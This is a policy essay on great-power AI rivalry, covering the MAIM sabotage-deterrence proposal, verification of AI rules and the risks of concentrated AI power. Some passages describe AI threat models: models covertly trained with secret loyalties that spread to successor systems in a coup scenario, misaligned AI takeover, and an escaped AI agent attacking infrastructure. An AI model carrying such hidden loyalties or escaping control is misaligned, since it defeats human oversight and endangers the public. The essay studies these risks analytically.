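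Fear of sabotage alone could just as easily produce a panicky first strike, so the proposal includes several conditions meant to keep it stable. Rivals should tell each other which activities would provoke an attack and how they would escalate. They should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. They also need a way to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots. They would rely on spying at first and, if possible, agreed inspections later.

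MAIM threatens to make a state's bid for dominance fail, so it is closer to deterrence by denial than to mutual assured destruction, which deters by threatening punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that because sabotage works by stopping the bid, it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the comparison with the Cold War counts against MAIM, because peace then depended on neither superpower being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

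Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect MAIM to stop terrorists, so they propose a separate policy of nonproliferation, which means tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into AI systems. The third part of their strategy is for states to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

Mueller, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, criticised MAIM in March 2025, the month it appeared. They argued that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

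The strength of this deterrent depends on what a state can keep if it holds back. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 10 to a state, and a slower programme that its rivals would leave alone is worth 2. If sabotage would destroy both, the bid has the higher expected value unless sabotage is at least 80% likely to succeed. If rivals would leave the state with nothing even when it held back, the bid is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success. The threat is therefore most likely to work if it targets a few especially dangerous activities and leaves ordinary AI development alone, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

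They also argue that MAIM would be worth having even against a state that refused to stop. Minor sabotage would slow the project and force the state to spend money on protection instead of research. The state would also reveal its intentions by rejecting every warning. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a state down, but a state that keeps racing has not been deterred.

### Seeing what a rival has built

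A government can threaten only the projects it knows about. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, data centres and computing power, which spies can count most easily, are poor guides to progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning can matter as much, and satellite photographs show none of them. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

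Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI program. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and respond too late. Because the harm from the second mistake could be permanent, a nervous government will accept a high risk of the first. If it thinks being dominated is ten times as bad as the conflict its sabotage would start, it will attack whenever it puts the chance of a real bid above 10%. Its rival can work this out too and may attack first.

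The number of places to watch makes monitoring harder. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models in 2025, some at several sites. Chinese firms are probably harder to infiltrate, though they publish more of their models. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent who copies a rival's research plans to check on its progress has still stolen them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They argue that inspections and regular talks would reduce the dangers, and that governments are more likely to accept inspections if the alternative is sabotage. Arnold objects that the AI-assisted inspection tools they have in mind don't exist yet. The standing threat of attack under MAIM also means that a false alarm may lead to a damaged data centre, rather than just the extra spending and spying it would cause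 in an ordinary race.

Covert gains in software are the hardest case, because a laboratory could make them in a building that rivals had already inspected. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, and that a sudden jump would be surprising given how steady progress has been. DeepSeek's success partly fits that view, since it brought a follower closer to the frontier but not far beyond it. But MAIM is supposed to protect states from sudden jumps even if they are unlikely, and steady progress in the past is weak evidence of what will happen once AI systems do the research.

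### Where the red line is

A threat works better if the other side knows what would trigger it. Rehman and colleagues could find no obvious point at which a state should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the point at which a rival has a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation entirely by themselves. They add that a threat can deter even if its trigger isn't precisely defined. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be.

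The cyberattack example is of limited help because a power grid failure is obvious, while a laboratory hands over its research to AI gradually. It is hard to say how a rival should interpret a laboratory where AI runs nine-tenths of the experiments and people approve the rest. The laboratory could also keep a few people involved just to avoid crossing a line drawn at full automation.

David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so a state that waited for it to begin before acting would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if they could see enough of each other's work. An earlier line would give states more time to respond, but it would also forbid more ordinary research, making the programme a cautious state could keep less valuable.

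### Dispersed and hardened data centres

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, which makes the threat hard to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind the smaller task of spoiling one training run. To do that, an attacker only needs to corrupt the software or reach the few sites where the run takes place.

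But sabotaging a training run only delays a rival. Its researchers keep their knowledge and will protect the next attempt better. They could divide the work among more sites, build spare capacity in allied countries or keep backups offline. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these measures take time and money, which a state in a close race can hardly spare. That is true at the start of a race, but a state well ahead can give up some of its lead to protect its work, and it is the state its rivals most want to stop.

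Fortifying a project can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. If rivals see that the project will be out of reach in a year, they may attack it before then. The worked example has the same structure, with q now being the chance that sabotage will still succeed.

### Whether sabotage would stay limited

Mueller's essay lists targets an attacker might choose, including chip factories, power stations, the models themselves, and researchers and investors, whom a state could threaten or kill. The attacks that are easiest to hide are the hardest to deter by threatening retaliation, though they probably do less damage. A threat to respond in kind is also weak, because a state that is losing the race may be glad to see both programmes wrecked.

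So a victim of sabotage would have to threaten something worse than equal damage, which could lead to war. Rehman and colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the bid for dominance to be the real aggression and sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect other governments to adopt this view as the stakes become clear. They say an agreed escalation ladder would let a state signal growing alarm in small steps before doing anything drastic. But they concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models.

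On the lower steps of the ladder, if sabotage is subtle enough to avoid a crisis, the victim may mistake it for a software fault and learn nothing from it. But a victim that recognises the sabotage as a warning may retaliate. The saboteur has to make the warning clear without provoking retaliation, and it can only guess how the victim will react.

### Protection instead of threats

Mueller later co-wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes an alternative. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter AI-enabled forces as rivals build them, rather than do whatever it takes to win the race or try to slow it. Rivals would then gain less by striking American data centres, and coming second would be less dangerous for the United States.

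Mazarr's version adds formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He bases this on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one state dominance over the others. As far as he can tell, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual.

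Rideout would protect data centres, while MAIM would leave them exposed. Which is safer depends on whether AI can give a state lasting dominance over a nuclear-armed rival. If it cannot, protection makes data centres less tempting targets without alarming rivals much. If it can, rivals will fear a protected project, and each improvement in its defences will give them a reason to act sooner. Fearon's argument makes the first case more likely, at least between nuclear powers, so Rideout seems the better choice for the United States and China. Much of it would be useful even if the race caused no war, because a data centre that can withstand Chinese hackers can also withstand most criminals. However, it is expensive, and private companies may refuse to pay for defences that slow them down.

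### Promises not to exploit a lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using overwhelming AI power to threaten a rival's survival. Ordinary promises have two weaknesses. First, the gains from dominance might far exceed any penalty for breaking a promise. Suppose a government would lose 5 points in reputation by breaking its promise and gain 50 points by crushing its rival. An aggressive government would then make the promise as readily as a peaceful one, so the rival could learn nothing from the promise. Second, governments change, and a president who means to keep the promise may have a successor who doesn't.

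Some of Patell and Guest's proposals are modest, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, or changing who has the power to start a war. Others would make trampling difficult or impossible, but the most reassuring of these tend to depend on technology that does not yet exist. They admit that these measures would probably not be enough to reassure a rival that was certain America would gain such power and want to use it.

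Rivals are unlikely to be that certain of being trampled. To expect it, they must believe that decisive dominance is possible, that America is about to achieve it, and that America would use it against them. If a rival gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall chance is 51%, just above the 50% at which the declining state in the worked example attacks. If American promises lower only the third to 60%, the overall chance falls to 38%. The figures are invented, but they show how a promise could prevent a war even if nobody fully believed it. The promise may not have to last for ever, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

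### What the game models add

A simple race between two countries is often a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by competing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models each country as choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of reaching AGI first is larger than the perceived risks of accelerating. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

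*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game in which the United States and China can choose sabotage. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in the basic game both choose to sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike each makes competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, since repetition often helps players cooperate.

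In Root's basic game, both sides sabotage each other, and this leaves both worse off. That should worry supporters of MAIM, who hope that the threat of sabotage will make both sides hold back so that neither has to act on it. Cooperation, in the form of support for nonproliferation, becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and loss of control. As in any such model, the results depend on the payoffs assigned to each outcome, which nobody has measured.

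### What people did in exercises

RAND has also run exercises that put people into imaginary AI crises. Rich Girven reports that its "Day After AGI" project held 52 two-hour exercises over about a year, using nine scenarios. They totalled more than 1,400 player-hours, so each exercise averaged roughly 13 players.

*Two Moonshots* is the scenario closest to preventive war. Players advised the American president after intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted government help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even though these would have meant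 bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

This supports Mueller's point that beliefs about AI matter more than the facts, at least for the players. But they were all playing American officials, so the exercise provides little evidence about Beijing. The players also wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether a claim to have reached AGI was true and what advantage it would bring. A government acting on MAIM would need to know the same things about a foreign laboratory that was trying to hide them.

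In a different scenario, which begins with a large cyberattack of unknown origin, the players mainly wanted to find out who was responsible so that they could choose a response. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was an AI agent acting by itself. Deterring governments would not prevent such an attack, because no government would have decided to launch it.

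Another game, *Intelligence Rising*, gives players the roles of rival governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, and the game's developers say that this concern has grown over time. Players face no real consequences, and a game about an AI race encourages them to treat the race as decisive, so how often they attack is a poor guide to how often real governments would. The game does show that people faced with a rival's breakthrough can come up with the idea of a preventive attack on their own.

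### Whom the threat can reach

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can work only if the target has large, identifiable facilities and its opponent can damage them. The United States and China meet both conditions. MAIM also covers companies in either country, because a foreign government that feared their work could attack them directly. A state without frontier data centres has little to sabotage, though it might still attack someone else's. MAIM does not cover the kinds of AI weapon that states already have, since a government can attack a hospital's computers or build drone swarms without seeking dominance.

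This kind of deterrence doesn't work on small groups. A terrorist cell can download an open-weight model or rent access under a false name, so it doesn't need to train a frontier model in a stadium-sized building. A missile strike on a data centre wouldn't delete copies that people have already downloaded. The group would also never cross the red line, because it isn't seeking world power.

MAIM could still indirectly reduce or increase the danger from such groups. If it slowed the most advanced projects, defenders would have longer to prepare. But it also relies on constant espionage against the laboratories that hold the most dangerous models, and a spy who can read a model's weights can usually copy them.

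Fearon expects AI to matter less for war between great powers than for giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction, which he considers the larger threat. He thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in preventing this, as Washington and Moscow came to have in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects it to be much harder, because the same biological research has enormous peaceful benefits and is difficult to monitor. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* reports that the capability players most wanted in a scenario about AI-assisted biological weapons was better surveillance and early warning of disease.

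## Would it be safer if one country or a few companies controlled advanced AI?

Ending fragmentation makes sense only if whatever replaces it is safer. There are three main ways to reduce the number of independent builders:

- **One state far ahead.** Other states keep building AI, but the leader's systems are so much better that it can afford to slow down and can set terms for everyone else.
- **One joint international project.** Rival states pool their most advanced work and agree not to compete with it.
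- **A few companies under one government.** The companies stay private, but a single state decides who may build frontier models and on what conditions.

### The case for a clear leader

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and thought the US government would end up running the project that built it. He argued that if America and China were close, stopping would be too risky for either, even when its safety tests went badly. A country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to get safety right. Once America was clearly going to win, it could offer not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for China accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

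In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by denying rivals advanced chips, and then share the benefits with countries that join them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a close race would make companies less careful and governments reluctant to regulate. It also predicts that safety talks with China will go better if America is well ahead.

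There is some evidence that the followers are less careful. Anthropic cites an American government test that used a common jailbreaking technique to make openly malicious requests. DeepSeek's R1-0528 went along with 94% of them, while the American models tested for comparison went along with 8%. But DeepSeek was already behind, and a larger American lead would not make it more careful. A larger lead could still give defenders more time to prepare. Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer" would grow from about seven months to a year or two, as long as nobody stole the leader's models or released them openly.

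Aschenbrenner and Amodei value a lead largely because the leader can use it to improve safety. That benefit depends on the leader being willing to slow down, and President Trump has mostly treated the lead as something to keep. Asked on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). According to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams, he added the next day that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ. The White House Accord, which he signed two weeks later, did not limit the speed of AI development.

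### What safety would cost the leader

One common objection to safety rules is that they would hand the lead to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from late 2025, estimated how much of America's lead the rules would use up. It put America's computing power at ten times China's, which it treated as a lead of one to two years. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities might cost $25 million, or 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies thought that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1% of the training cost. The post allowed another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

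If safety rules added 2% to costs, America's advantage over China in computing power would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times. Assuming a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and each doubling of computing power buys the same amount of time, America would lose three to six days of its lead. Even if the rules doubled the cost of training, America would keep a fivefold advantage and lose roughly four to seven months. The post argues that selling China advanced chips would do far more damage, since it could reduce the advantage to about twofold. Some safety measures might even protect the lead, because good security keeps out spies and chip tracking makes smuggling harder.

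This is a good answer to people who oppose testing and disclosure because of China. It does not cover deliberately slowing down, which Amodei called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if spent on alignment research. His plan has three steps: place outside evaluators in every frontier company, agree on limits among companies in democratic countries, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

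The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* discusses a proposal for America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. This is possible only if China slows down more. With a lead of about seven months, America could pause for seven months before China drew level. To slow down by one to two years and still finish 12 to 24 months ahead, it would have to delay China by 17 to 41 months. Chip controls alone are unlikely to achieve that, so either America's slowdown has to be short or China has to agree to slow down too.

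### The risks of racing for a lead

*Against racing to AGI* argues that trying to win is a mistake even for the likely winner. It lists five catastrophic risks, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
- Someone uses AI that works as intended to dominate the world.
- A country starts a preventive war to stop a rival.
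- Many smaller disruptions add up until society collapses.
- People gradually hand so much power to AI that they can no longer take it back.

Racing leaves less time to deal with any of these risks. They also rest on different assumptions, so a reader who finds one far-fetched still has to consider the others. Alignment research directly addresses only the takeover by AI. If each risk had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%, and perfectly aligned AI would reduce it only to about 19%. The other dangers need laws, treaties and changes in public institutions, which take time however fast the technology moves.

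Speed also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make racing acceptable. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that find a model dangerous are also of little use if competitive pressure keeps the company from stopping.

The paper presents the choice of whether to race as a game between two countries. Each gets 3 points if neither races. Advocates of racing assume that a country racing alone gets 4 and its rival 0, and that each gets 2 if both race, so racing is better whatever the rival does. The paper lowers the payoff for racing together to 1 because of the added risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning may not bring dominance. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though if the rival is certain to race, racing is still better by 1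 point to 0.

The argument therefore depends on whether one country's choice affects the other's. Suppose China will certainly race if America does, and will race with probability r if America holds back. Holding back is worth 3 × (1 − r) to America and racing is worth 1, so holding back is better if r is below two-thirds. With the payoffs that advocates of racing assume, r would have to be below one-third. These limits are only illustrative, because the points are meant only to rank the outcomes, but they show that an American official can prefer restraint without trusting China completely.

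Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge University, thinks talk of a race makes the rival more likely to race. She accepts that countries will compete over AI, but argues that calling the competition an arms race encourages nationalism, sidelines middle powers such as Britain and leaves less room for collaboration. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, summarises the collection that includes her essay. The collection warns that the race framing can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

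Companies have helped spread this framing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

China's behaviour gives this view some support. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. But China also has economic and military reasons to catch up in chips and models, and these would remain even if American officials stopped using the word "race". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also claimed that no real race was under way, citing modest government investment. That claim has been harder to defend since November 2025, when a US executive order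 compared the urgency of the country's AI effort to that of the Manhattan Project.

A lead may also be hard to keep. According to *Against racing to AGI*, AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five can stop the best-resourced state hackers. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China builds it first. Chinese planners are presumably considering similar steps in case the United States does.

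### A joint project

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis revived the idea for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

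If every country capable of frontier work joined a joint project, the main reason for preventive war would disappear, since no country could fall behind a project it partly owned. Members could also hold back a dangerous model without worrying that a competitor would release one. But China would see a project that included only the democracies as no different from an American lead.

Countries are moving towards two separate blocs. China's new AI organisation has Russia and Brazil among its founders but no major Western power, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). The problem of who moves first also remains. America would have to share its most valuable technology with its partners before it could be sure they had closed their own laboratories. If the joint project later broke up, every member would keep the shared knowledge.

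More limited cooperation avoids some of this. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that rivals could work together on particular problems, such as how to prevent misuse, without merging their laboratories.

### A few companies under one government

The United States could get much closer to this arrangement by giving its leading companies more power to set the rules. Amodei's second step would move toward this, since companies may need exemptions from competition law before they can agree to limit how fast they develop AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

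*Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the London research institute Chatham House, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against using it as an excuse to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. According to Shorouk News' *باحث بريطاني*, an Egyptian report on the article, Krasodomski sees no solution without some kind of agreement between America and China. Some in Washington are also suspicious of motives. Common Dreams reports that Vice President JD Vance called companies' pleas for government regulation a Trojan horse.

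Companies can sincerely support safety rules and still benefit from them. A $25 million test adds 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 25% to the cost of a $100 million one. The American bills that Astral Codex Ten examined avoid this problem by applying only to the biggest companies. A ban on foreign models would be harder to design fairly. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would fall hardest on firms that cannot afford the largest American labs' fees.

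Private companies can also restrain a government, but perhaps not for long. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses a company's dispute with the Pentagon over who decides how the armed forces may use its models. A developer wants to keep the limits it has built in, while a military customer says that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Once a model becomes indispensable to national security, the state is likely to insist on deciding how it is used, and it can take over a few companies more easily than many.

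### How a small group could seize power

A government or company that led in AI could turn it against its own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs help from soldiers, officials and technicians, who may refuse or tell someone. AI makes coups easier by doing these people's work. Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing the plot. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has a 0.004% chance of staying secret. If AI does the work of 980 of them, the chance rises to 82%.

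Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which it could help:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so an illegal order would meet no resistance.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them covertly. If that model then helped to build its successors, the loyalty could pass to them, and eventually to systems used throughout the government and the armed forces.
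- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the strongest models for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else had a comparable defence.

All three are easier when there is only one project. If ten developers supply a government, a secret loyalty in one model affects only part of the government's systems, and another company's model might detect it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that several independent bodies oversee the most capable systems and have access to them, and that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup.

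Fragmentation does not fully protect against a seizure of power, because more developers also means more people in a position to attempt one. A Chinese rival would do little to protect American democracy, and might give an American president a pretext for secrecy. But foreign rivals do limit what a usurper could do abroad. No state has ever been free of checks from other countries and companies. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, observes that even after the Cold War, when America had no equal, they were still strong enough to check its government.

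The benefits and dangers of a single leader largely depend on whether AI can bring world dominance. If it can, the leader could make everyone follow safety rules, but could also abolish everyone's freedom. CNAS thinks that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. If that is right, the leader would be less of a threat to other countries, but also much less able to impose rules on them. A coup at home is possible in either case, because the plotters only need to be stronger than their fellow citizens.

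### Comparing the arrangements

Nobody has measured how these arrangements would perform, so the ratings below are rough judgements based on the arguments for and against each.

| Arrangement | Misuse by small groups | War between states | Seizure of power | Carelessness through rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals without common rules | High, because one open release reaches everyone | Moderate | Lower, while rivals can check one another | High |
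| One state far ahead | Lower until followers catch up | High while others might still stop the leader | High | Low if the lead is secure, high while racing for it |
| One joint project | Low if members stop all other projects | Low if every major power joins | Moderate to high, depending on who controls it | Low |
| A few companies under one government | Lower for their own models, unchanged for foreign open ones | Moderate | High if the state takes them over | Moderate, because companies and countries still compete |

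A joint project seems the best option in theory, but it is also the one governments are least likely to accept. The choice between fragmentation and a single leader depends on whether the greater danger is engineered pandemics, which are a good reason to want fewer AI developers, or dictatorship, which is a good reason to want more.

### Common rules without a single builder

Common rules could avoid some of this trade-off, because they control how people build AI without limiting how many people build it. Airbus and Boeing compete fiercely, but neither can get ahead by skipping tests, because neither can sell an airliner in Europe or America until regulators have certified it.

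A single developer might still be careless. The Soviet state had no domestic competitor in nuclear power. In 1975 an accident near Leningrad revealed a dangerous flaw in one of its reactor designs, and officials hid the flaw from operators at other plants. Eleven years later a reactor of the same type exploded at Chernobyl. An AI monopoly would have no rivals to beat, but it may still have deadlines, budgets and mistakes to hide. Outsiders would also have no comparable system to test its claims against.

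Governments have so far paid more attention to control than to rules. Chatham House observes that both Washington and Beijing focus on who may have AI models rather than on what the models do. Chip controls, for example, do not stop an American company from acting recklessly.

Unlike control by one country or a few companies, common rules leave every developer in place, so a single company that breaks them can undo much of their benefit. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* adds that rules should not put more cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. A rule that only careful developers follow puts them at a disadvantage, so each developer needs some way to know that its rivals are complying.

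## Can common rules be verified, and would they lower the risk?

"Common guardrails" could mean several kinds of rule. They address different steps of the argument, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Kind of rule | What it would change | What someone must see to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | Less reward for rushing, and more time for defenders | Unreleased models and training runs |
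| Tests before release | Fewer skipped precautions, and fewer models that can help with mass harm | The model and the developer's own tests |
| Limits on spread | Fewer people with dangerous models | Open releases, which are public, and security inside laboratories, which isn't |
| Human control of weapons | Less chance that speed or error defeats deterrence | Software and procedures inside armed forces |
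| Incident hotlines | Less chance that an accident starts a war | Only whether the other side answers |

A ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models would be unusually easy to check, because publishing weights is a public act and anyone can then test the model. It would also directly target the spread of these models. But by the time anyone notices a breach, thousands of people may have downloaded the model.

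### What nuclear inspectors can count

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine states have them now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament.

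The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Many states relied on a superpower's protection, bombs were expensive, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War, after which they obtained wider powers.

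Even so, inspection made cheating harder. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that Iran had much more difficulty hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted the treaty's safeguards.

AI lacks the physical bottleneck that makes this possible. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, and a state that gives a bomb away has one fewer. A model is a file, so its owner can give away a copy and keep the original. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each and fit on a pocket-sized drive. The politics also differ from those of the late 1960s, when Washington and Moscow both had the bomb and wanted to keep it from others. China suspects that American limits on AI are meant to keep it behind.

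### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it, and at about the same time began expanding its own biological weapons programme into the largest in history, with tens of thousands of staff.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the plant, and any formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

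The lack of inspection also meant that American compliance did little to encourage Soviet restraint. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but Soviet scientists later said they had assumed it continued in secret.

Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss a determined cheat and expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The convention still does some good, since no state now openly claims to have biological weapons, and a state with a secret arsenal can hardly use it to threaten anyone. AI probably resembles biology more than uranium, because the same laboratories and skills serve both peaceful and military work, and outsiders have little evidence to tell the two apart.

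### Hotlines and rules for close encounters

During the Cuban missile crisis, important messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct line in 1963. According to a 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence policy publication, the United States used the line during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship.

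The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to stop American and Soviet warships from harassing one another, which had sometimes led to collisions. It required captains to keep clear, to signal what they were about to do, and not to simulate attacks on the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the meetings continued even when relations were bad in the early 1980s. The agreement worked less well when one side wanted a confrontation. In 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

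Neither agreement needed inspectors. A captain could see whether a destroyer was about to ram his ship, and both governments had good reason to avoid a war by mistake. But the victim of a cyberattack by an AI agent may not know whether a government ordered the attack, a criminal ran the agent or a company lost control of it. A quick message saying that a company's agent had escaped and that engineers were shutting it down could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

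The US-China AI channel belongs with these two agreements. War on the Rocks classifies it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and helps them communicate. It would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of enforcement. The analysis still considers such measures worthwhile because they can often improve on the status quo during a crisis, and a rival's departure from expected behaviour gives early warning. A trusted line would be useful in a situation like the one the analysis describes from the spring of 2026, when a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during American operations against Iran.

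There are good reasons to doubt that the new channel will earn that trust. Voluntary measures are easy to abandon, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Talks can become an end in themselves. China also has a poor record of answering calls. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

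The Singaporean researcher Manoj Harjani told Lim and Kok that the plan also leaves out the private sector, although both governments would depend on companies to report incidents.

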